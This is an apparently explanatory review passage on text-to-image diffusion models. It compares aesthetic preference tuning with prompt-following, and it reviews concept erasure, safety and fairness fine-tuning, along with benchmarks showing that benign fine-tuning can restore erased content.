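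The two models trained on prompt-following rewards, PrefFlux and the GenEval-tuned model, had slightly higher success rates than their base models, though the gains of 3.7 and 1.6 points are small for a test with one picture per prompt and different random noise each time. So reinforcement learning alone doesn't produce the bias, and the choice of reward matters. Adding a measure of faithfulness to the prompt to a preference score may not be enough to prevent the bias, since DanceFlux was trained on CLIP similarity as well as HPSv2.1.

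### Two unreliable comparisons

Guo and colleagues treat Playground 2.5 as a tuned version of SDXL. Playground 2.5 succeeded less often than SDXL (58.0% against 71.7%), but its HPSv3 score fell slightly more between the original and altered prompts (4.17 points against 4.04). Its HPSv2 and ImageReward scores also fell more. They explain SDXL's smaller drops by noting that its ordinary pictures were already poor, which left less room for its scores to fall.

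A more basic problem with this comparison is that Playground seems to use SDXL's architecture with weights trained from scratch. If so, the two models also differ in their pre-training data, and the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of aesthetic tuning. The DanceFlux and PickScore comparisons don't have this problem.

FLUX.1 Krea did best in the Flux family, although Krea had tuned it towards a definite taste. Sources disagree about which model Krea started from. Guo and colleagues name flux-pro-raw in one place and flux-dev-raw in others. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* names flux-dev-raw and says Krea found the existing open models too heavily tuned to customise further. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the announcement by the company behind Flux, confirms that the company supplied a specialised base model for fine-tuning. But the company's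 download page for the model lists the ordinary FLUX.1-dev as the base.

Krea's lead researcher added on the forum Hacker News that the team had distilled the model from its own system, Krea 1, meaning that they had trained it to imitate Krea 1. The accounts are mostly consistent if the new model started from flux-dev-raw's weights and was then trained to imitate Krea 1, and if the download page reflects only that the model works with software written for FLUX.1-dev.

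FLUX.1-dev is therefore probably not the model that Krea tuned, and the rise from 56.0% to 78.3% doesn't show that Krea's kind of tuning helps with unusual requests. The raw model may have followed them even better than the tuned one. Guo and colleagues recognise that the result could be explained by the lightly tuned starting point or by the use of one team's taste instead of a general one. Testing flux-dev-raw on the same 300 prompts would help decide between these explanations.

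Krea's researcher described a compromise between a "stable, collapsed, boring model" and an "unstable, diverse, explorative" one. The researcher wrote that it is easy to get perfect anatomy by letting the model collapse to a narrow range of images. Weights & Biases also describes Krea's tuning as deliberate narrowing. A model can have a strong house style and still respond to requests that depart from it.

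### The case for a pleasing default

Most people who type a short prompt probably want an attractive picture without having to describe the lighting. A commenter on Hacker News argued similarly that someone who asks for "a cat reading a book" should get a realistic cat, and that anyone who wants a drawing can be expected to ask for one. A model has to fill in unstated details somehow, and a widely shared preference is a reasonable guide.

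Guo and colleagues argue that even a standard that benefits most users shouldn't replace what a particular user has asked for. They compare a model that overrides such requests to a sorting machine that throws away every sour pineapple, even those meant for a customer who ordered them. They add that developers may favour polished images to protect their own reputation, and that users can't resist a system's aesthetic if it never produces anything else. Their argument doesn't extend to unsafe images, but they don't count a picture as unsafe merely for showing the horrors of war in order to oppose it.

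The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The commenter's argument holds only if users who ask for something different get it, and with DanceFlux they often don't. Nano Banana's pictures for ordinary captions scored about as high as FLUX.1-dev's, yet it followed 99% of the altered prompts, and its score on those dropped to 2.7. Developers therefore don't have to give up an attractive default to respect unusual requests, although they can't copy Nano Banana's training because it isn't public.

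People don't always want literal obedience either. In *the rise of opinionated models*, the author had Claude describe a photograph of a cat in a living room and gave the description to an OpenAI model and FLUX.1 Krea. He judged OpenAI's picture more correct but liked Krea's better. This is one person's view of one picture, but it illustrates why developers don't train on prompt-following alone. Nobody in this debate has measured how often users ask for disfavoured traits. Such a measurement would help show how many people the problem affects.

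### Letting users set the preference

Guo and colleagues tried negative guidance, in which the user lists traits to avoid, such as "sharp" or "bright", and the program steers the image away from them during generation. Two versions, VSF and NAG, could make Flux models produce the requested unattractive pictures, and the results were sometimes better than Nano Banana's. But both versions needed careful tuning of the negative prompts and other settings, which is a lot of extra work for users who have already described what they want.

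Developers can also reward prompt-following and aesthetic preference separately during training. Lee, Millon and colleagues do this for Krea 2. They break each prompt into requirements that a judge model can check one by one, and reward the image for meeting them. A separate model supplies the aesthetic reward. If a prompt asks for blur, a blurred image can earn a higher reward for following the prompt even if its aesthetic reward is lower. The outcome still depends on how the two rewards are weighted, and the team reports no test on requests for disfavoured traits. Cloudflare's product page *Krea 2 Large* says the larger version has "softer post-training" and recommends it for motion blur, grain and other raw looks, but gives no measurements.

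Krea 2 also lets users supply reference images for style, mix several, and adjust the strength of each. Its automatic prompt expander poses a different risk because it adds details the user never mentioned. During training, the expander tended to settle on a single safe style that earned high rewards. Lee, Millon and colleagues added a reward for visual variety among images made for the same prompt, and variety collapsed when they reduced that reward too far. They also rewarded the expander for staying faithful to the original request.

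Users could also turn down the strength of preference guidance, but this helps only if the base model follows the request. Personal models learn one user's taste. Guo and colleagues mention earlier work that trains a small adapter for each user, but note that it didn't cover deliberately degraded images.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, infer a user's taste from a single picture without any training. A vision-language model describes the picture's style, mood, theme and visual elements in keywords, then uses them to enrich the user's prompt and plan where each object should go. The program also adds the encoded keywords to the encoded prompt:

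$$P = \tau(y) + \alpha\,\text{Proj}_\perp\big(\tau(y_{\text{key}})\big)$$

Here $y$ is the enriched prompt, $y_{\text{key}}$ the keywords, $\tau$ the text encoder and $\alpha$ the strength, which Li and colleagues set to 0.7. $\text{Proj}_\perp$ keeps only the part of the keyword vector perpendicular to the prompt vector. If the prompt vector were (3, 0) and the keyword vector (1, 2), adding 0.7 × (0, 2) would give (3, 1.4), leaving the first number, which represents the prompt's own content, unchanged.

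Li and colleagues report that, with SDXL as the generator, the method beat earlier ones on automatic measures and in human evaluations. Their reference pictures included emotional scenes, art and film images, so the method can convey a dark mood as well as a cheerful one. But it expresses the user's taste mainly through the text input, and DanceFlux often failed to act on explicit text. Running the method on DanceFlux with blurred or sad reference pictures would show whether it can overcome a preference that tuning has built into the weights.

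## Safety and fairness terms, and what later fine-tuning does to them

Developers want a model to follow most prompts, but they don't want it to produce pornography, or only men when the prompt is "a doctor". They can change how the model responds to particular words, train it to favor safe images over unsafe ones, or set target proportions for a group of images. People who download such a model often fine-tune it again on their own harmless images, which can undo part of the safety training.

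### Erasing a concept

ESD, a method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) by Gandikota and colleagues, runs classifier-free guidance in reverse. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the frozen base model, $c$ a prompt that names the unwanted concept and $\varnothing$ the empty prompt. The tuned model learns to answer $c$ with the prediction

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_0(z_t, \varnothing) - \lambda\left[\epsilon_0(z_t, c) - \epsilon_0(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

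by minimising $\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon^*\rVert^2$. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, build a newer method on a target of the same form.

The bracketed term is the shift that the concept's name causes in the prediction. ESD subtracts this shift instead of adding more of it, as guidance does. If the base model predicts 0.3 for some element with the concept and 0.2 without it, $\lambda = 1$ gives a target of 0.1. During generation, guidance amplifies the difference between the predictions with and without the concept. At a scale of 7.5, the base model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. The erased model's is 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.1 = −0.55, provided that fine-tuning hasn't changed its prediction for the empty prompt.

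This target also fits the reweighting formula. At each noise level, it multiplies the base model's distribution by $1/p(c \mid z_t)^\lambda$, where $p(c \mid z_t)$ is the probability that a noisy image belongs to the concept. With $\lambda = 1$, an image with a 90% probability gets one ninetieth of the weight of one with a 1% probability. But the loss applies only to the prompts used in training, so it changes how the model responds to the concept's name, and the network may still be able to draw the concept.

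Other erasure methods change different parts of the model. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly from a formula, and RECE builds on it. AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder by training against adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around the safety training.

### Training on safe and unsafe pairs

Diffusion-DPO can be used for safety without changing its loss, by training on pairs in which the preferred image is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. AlignGuard (2025) uses machine-generated pairs to train separate LoRA modules for different kinds of harm, then merges them. Unlike ESD's target, each pair includes an example of what the model should draw instead. Training is meant to raise the model's error on the unsafe image, but as in other uses of Diffusion-DPO, it can also raise the error on the safe image, which lowers quality.

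Some methods pair prompts instead of images. DES trains the text encoder to give an unsafe prompt nearly the same embedding as a safe one, and leaves the denoising network unchanged. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) proposes an online reinforcement learning method that needs neither a fixed dataset nor a reward model trained specifically to recognise unsafe images.

### Setting proportions for a group of images

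Erasure and safety pairs cannot correct a model that draws nearly all doctors as men, because no single picture of a male doctor is wrong. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced a loss with a target for the whole batch of images.

1. The model generates $N$ images for a prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability $h_k(x_i)$ that the person in image $i$ belongs to class $k$.
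2. The program draws $N$ labels at random from the desired distribution, such as half women and half men. It matches labels to images so that the images need to change as little as possible overall.
3. Averaging over such draws gives the probability that each image receives each label. The likeliest label becomes the image's target $y_i$, with confidence $c_i$.
4. Images with a confidence below a threshold $C$ drop out, and the others contribute a classification loss.

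$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge C]\,\big(-\log h_{y_i}(x_i)\big)$$

Suppose the prompt is "a doctor", the batch has four images, and the goal is equal numbers of women and men.

| Image | Classifier's probability of "woman" | Chance of receiving the label "woman" | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 94% | Woman | 0.11 |
| B | 0.4 | 69% | Woman | 0.92 |
| C | 0.2 | 31% | Man | 0.22 |
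| D | 0.1 | 6% | Man | 0.11 |

If the threshold is low enough to keep all four images, the loss mostly pushes B toward its target. If C had clearly shown a woman, B would have ranked third and its target would have been "man". An image's target therefore depends on the other images in the batch.

The gradient passes back through the classifier and the sampling steps, much as in DRaFT. The target proportions can be unequal. Shen, Du and colleagues also trained a model to show 75% young and 25% old people while balancing gender and race.

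Two further terms limit how much image quality drops. One keeps each picture similar to the base model's picture from the same noise, and the other keeps faces realistic. They partly work against the fairness term, because changing a person's apparent gender requires changing the picture. The classifier's mistakes also affect training, as a reward model's do. The fairness loss has no term for explicit requests such as "a male nurse", so a developer has to test these separately.

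### What safety tuning costs

By the usual measures, ESD does little harm to image quality. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove nudity. The share of test images with exposed body parts fell from 33.4% to 1.8%, while FID rose only from 16.5 to 18.0.

Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that such measures miss much of the damage. They tested methods for removing sexual content with TIFA and four GenEval skills: drawing one object, drawing two, counting and colour. TIFA breaks about 4,000 prompts into more than 25,000 questions, such as how many birds there are, and a vision-language model answers them from the picture. In the table, CLIPScore measures the similarity between image and prompt, and the last column gives the average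 success rate of four kinds of adversarial prompt and one set of openly unsafe prompts.

| Model | TIFA | GenEval, four skills | CLIPScore | FID | Unsafe prompts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 67.6% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 59.8 | 26.4 | 15.9 | 1.2% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 17.5 | 18.1% |
| DES | 71.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 16.2 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 46.7 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 2.5% |
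| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 20.7 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 36.2 | 23.8 | 24.9 | 7.4% |

The losses are uneven. AdvUnlearn's TIFA counting score fell from 63.6 to 44.5, and MACE's GenEval score for drawing two objects fell from 34.9 to 8.8. DES is the best example of how FID can mislead, because its FID improved while its TIFA results got worse.

However, CLIPScore is less misleading than the paper's title suggests. Yousaf and colleagues tested ten models, and CLIPScore ranks them in the same order as TIFA, apart from one tie. It mainly understates the loss. DES's fall from 26.5 to 25.5 looks negligible, but its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points. AlignGuard's developers also reported its side effects using FID and CLIPScore, which don't test counts or colours directly.

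Yousaf and colleagues trace much of the damage to the text encoder. Safety training moves the encoded prompts closer together, which leaves the denoising network with less to tell them apart by. They measure the spread of $B$ encoded prompts $\mathbf{z}_i$, each scaled to length 1, as the average squared distance from their mean:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert \mathbf{z}_i - \bar{\mathbf{z}}\rVert^2$$

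DES reduced the spread to 80% of the base model's, and AdvUnlearn reduced it to 72%. With DES, the spread shrank most for food prompts, to 68%, and their TIFA scores also fell the most, by 13 points.

A correlation like this could have another cause, but Yousaf and colleagues also changed the spread directly. Their method, SAGE, adds the penalty $\max(0,\, S_{\text{base}} - S)$ to DES, which raised the TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5. Adding a second term, which keeps similar prompts close together, raised it to 75.4. The success rate of unsafe prompts rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%. So for sexual content in this older model, strong safety didn't require a large loss of faithfulness.

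### Harmless pictures that weakened safety

*Safety Alignment Backfires* showed early on that benign fine-tuning can bring removed content back. Kim and colleagues took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD or SDD, a related method, had removed nudity, and fine-tuned them on three sets of drawings. The Pokémon set has up to 848 pictures, mostly of creatures. The Naruto set shows characters from an anime series. The researchers built the Danbooru set from user-drawn anime art, intending it to be close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. They checked all the pictures by hand for exposed body parts, and they generated captions without harmful words.

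The table gives the percentage of images with exposed body parts, averaged over explicit and suggestive prompts. "Full" and "LoRA" describe the kind of update, and "separate LoRAs" is the proposed remedy.

| Model | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no safety training | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD, full | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
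| ESD, LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| ESD, separate LoRAs | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| SDD, full | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| SDD, separate LoRAs | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Fine-tuning on the drawings slightly reduced nudity in the base model, which had no safety training, so the drawings didn't teach it nudity. In the safety-trained models, the same fine-tuning moved nudity back towards the base model's level. ESD's advantage over a base model tuned the same way shrank by about 18% after full fine-tuning on Pokémon and by about 70% after full fine-tuning on Danbooru.

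Other kinds of removed content also returned. On prompts for violent and otherwise harmful images, the share of ESD's outputs that a classifier judged inappropriate rose from 46.9% to an average of 65.3% after full fine-tuning. The base model averaged 79.7% after the same tuning.

Kim and colleagues' remedy, Modular LoRA, stores the safety training in one LoRA module and the new style in another. The developer takes the safety module off, trains the style module on the base model, and puts both on for generation:

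$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{style}}$$

The style module trains without the safety module, so it can't learn to cancel its effect. With ESD, an average of 6.1% of images showed exposed body parts after this fine-tuning, compared with 17.1% after ordinary LoRA tuning. The method was less effective for the other harmful content, where the share of inappropriate images still rose from 41.4% to 48.7%. It also relies on whoever fine-tunes the model having the safety module as a separate file and putting it back afterwards.

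Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on the Pokémon pictures. The share of its images containing artists' signatures rose from 3% to 25% for certain prompts, although the training pictures had no signatures. This result is harder to interpret as a loss of safety, because the prompts asked for signatures and the model's developer hasn't disclosed how it aligned the model.

### Eleven methods in one benchmark

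*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) extended the test to eleven safety methods. The name stands for safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness to benign fine-tuning. The main experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.5 and three tuning profiles.

| Profile | What it trains | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The whole denoising network | 10–20 |
| Moderate | Cross-attention layers only | 3–8 |
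| Lite | LoRA modules | 1–3 |

The general data consists of about 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO. The multilingual data has about 5,000 COCO image-caption pairs in each of Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi, with captions translated from English. The artistic and medical sets have about 5,000 images each; the first covers styles such as cartoons, comics and oil paintings, and the second contains scans and skin images. After the model is tuned, two classifiers check the images it generates from unsafe prompts.

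The robustness score compares harmfulness $h$ before and after tuning:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta h}}, \qquad \Delta h = h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}$$

By this formula, a score of 0.5 means harmfulness did not change, a higher score means it fell, and a lower score means it rose. The table gives the robustness scores and initial safety, where 1 means the classifiers flagged no images. The last three columns use the standard profile.

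| Method | Initial safety | Standard | Moderate | Lite | Multilingual | Artistic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.769 | 0.941 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.571 | 0.742 | 0.951 |
| SalUn | 0.998 | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.801 | 0.941 |
| EraseDiff | 0.988 | 0.726 | 0.692 | 0.942 | 0.502 | 0.843 | 0.886 |
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 | 0.291 | 0.606 | 0.697 |
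| SPM | 0.920 | 0.684 | 0.619 | 0.571 | 0.363 | 0.439 | 0.769 |
| MACE | 0.996 | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.756 | 0.852 | 0.786 |
| Scissorhands | 0.996 | 0.477 | 0.712 | 0.960 | 0.464 | 0.740 | 0.904 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 | 0.340 | 0.691 | 0.960 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.294 | 0.289 |
| FMN | 0.884 | 0.149 | 0.113 | 0.146 | 0.259 | 0.332 | 0.338 |

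The scores can rank the methods, but they don't show how much safety any method lost. If harmfulness is a percentage, as in SPQR's safety score, FMN's 0.149 means that harmfulness rose by only 1.7 percentage points. Even the benchmark's lowest score, 0.011 for AdvUnlearn on a set of adversarial prompts, would mean a rise of 4.5 points.

Some scores are also impossible under the formula. SalUn's images were harmful 0.2% of the time before tuning, so the rate could fall by at most 0.2 points, but a score of 1.000 requires a fall of more than 7 points. The LoRA scores of EraseDiff, Scissorhands, STEREO and MACE would also require negative harmfulness rates. If harmfulness were instead measured as a fraction between 0 and 1, every score would lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Alam and colleagues interpret scores near 1 as stable safety, which would fit a different formula. They don't report the harmfulness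 rates after tuning, which are needed to check which formula they used.

Alam and colleagues emphasise that a loss of safety can go unnoticed because other measures improve at the same time. After fine-tuning, FID improved for all eleven methods and prompt similarity for ten. By the printed formula, harmfulness rose for four of them under the standard profile: Scissorhands, STEREO, AdvUnlearn and FMN. A developer who checked only image quality and prompt similarity would have considered all four updates successful. Some of the improvement, however, came from reversing damage done by safety training. EraseDiff's FID improved most, falling by 217, because that training had badly damaged its images.

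LoRA harmed safety less than full tuning for six methods, more for four and equally for RECE. But the LoRA runs made far fewer passes over the data, so either the kind of update or the amount of training could explain the differences. Varying the LoRA rank gives clearer evidence. Raising it from 4 to 16 lowered ESD's score from 0.981 to 0.867 and UCE's from 0.923 to 0.671, which was worse than UCE's score with full tuning. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, nudity rose less with LoRA than with full tuning for ESD but more for SDD. A short, low-rank LoRA run is usually safer, but using LoRA isn't enough by itself to preserve safety.

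SPQR's overall score is the harmonic mean of its four parts, so one weak part lowers it sharply. RECE has the highest score on general data, 0.956, compared with 0.940 for UCE. The revised paper's text still lists 0.608 for RECE, a figure from the 2025 version, which scaled prompt adherence differently. RECE also scores highest on multilingual data and on the average of the artistic and medical results.

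RECE's lead in robustness doesn't make it the safest method, because robustness measures change from a method's own starting point, and RECE started with more harmful images than five of the others. Yousaf and colleagues found that 18.1% of unsafe prompts succeeded against it before any further tuning. AdvUnlearn had the lowest success rate in their test, 0.4%, but some of the lowest robustness scores in SPQR.

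The problem also occurs in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. With general data, ESD scored 0.603 on SDXL and 0.559 on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 0.684 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. UCE scored 0.861 on SDXL and 0.850 on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 0.942 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Rates before and after

Li and colleagues used several of the same methods to erase the concept "gun", then taught each model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. The table gives the rate at which the models still produced the erased concept. DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion are two common ways of teaching a model a new subject.

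| Method | Before | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| UCE | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| SPM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| FMN | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| SHACE | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Most of these rates are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 test prompts, so a rise of 0.02 may reflect a single image. ESD's rise after DreamBooth is much larger than that. An adversarial attack also succeeded more often against ESD after every kind of tuning. The attack's success rate rose from 0.20 to 0.51 after DreamBooth and to 0.60 after LoRA, although LoRA had seemed to do less damage than DreamBooth in the ordinary test.

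UCE held up well here, as it did in SPQR. FMN barely changed here but ranked last in SPQR's standard test, so a method's ranking depends on the concept and the data. FMN had also removed much less of the concept initially, so it had less safety to lose.

### Why removed content comes back

Safety training may suppress a concept without removing it from the weights. Kim and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. Nudity returned early in fine-tuning, before the model had learned the anime style, even though the drawings contained none. The researchers also subtracted the fine-tuning module from the original base model, which then produced less nudity. The module had therefore learned both the new style and something like the reverse of the safety training.

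AdvUnlearn's low scores are also consistent with suppression. AdvUnlearn usually changes the text encoder, while SPQR's standard profile trains only the denoising network. If SPQR used that form of AdvUnlearn, later tuning weakened safety without changing any weights the safety training had adjusted. This is plausible if the denoising network can still generate the concept and learns to respond differently to the altered text encoding.

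Suppression alone doesn't explain the differences between methods. Alam and colleagues suggest that safety survives tuning better when a method spreads it over many parts of the network than when it makes local edits. But they proposed this after seeing the results, and it fits UCE and RECE poorly, since both edit only cross-attention weights yet had the highest scores under full tuning. Another possible explanation is that later tuning has little to repair when a method barely damages the model. RECE's FID changed by only 1.4 in SPQR, which fits this explanation, but MACE's changed even less and its robustness was only middling.

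Harmful and harmless pictures also share features, so fine-tuning a network on pictures of people may restore some of its ability to generate naked ones. If so, training on pictures closer to the removed concept should undo more of the removal. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in every ordinary run, with Danbooru undoing more than Naruto, and Naruto more than Pokémon. In SPQR, nine of eleven methods scored higher after training on medical images than after training on artistic ones.

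Shared features can't be the whole cause, however. Dogs have little in common with guns, yet fine-tuning ESD's model on a dog made it generate guns again. SPQR's multilingual sets also use COCO photographs, but nine methods scored lower with translated captions than with English ones, which suggests that the link between words and images matters too. For seven methods, training only the cross-attention layers, which form that link, gave lower scores than training the whole network, even though it used fewer passes over the data.

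Li and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism. Cross-attention consists of many parallel units called heads, some of which hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning. The outputs of these stable heads also stay closest to the original model's after later tuning. Li and colleagues' method, SHACE, therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged during erasure, so that the safety training doesn't depend on them.

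Their control experiment supports only part of this idea. With no protected heads, the rate for guns rose from 0.00 to 0.34 after DreamBooth. It rose to only 0.06 with the 30 most stable heads protected, and to 0.04 with either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones. Protecting the stable heads worked best against the adversarial attack, which had a success rate of 0.16 after tuning, compared with 0.42 for random heads and 0.38 for the least stable. Most of that advantage existed before the later tuning, when the rates were 0.10, 0.34 and 0.28. Protecting some heads seems to matter more for persistence than choosing the stable ones.

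These three studies of later tuning cover erasure and related unlearning methods. They don't test preference training like AlignGuard's or later tuning on small sets of beautiful images like Alchemist, and they don't measure whether fairness training survives. The reweighting formula gives reason to worry about fairness, because ordinary fine-tuning pulls a model towards the proportions in its new data. If 90% of the doctors in a curated set are men and the captions don't mention gender, a model that had learned to draw equal numbers of men and women as doctors would move back towards 90% men.
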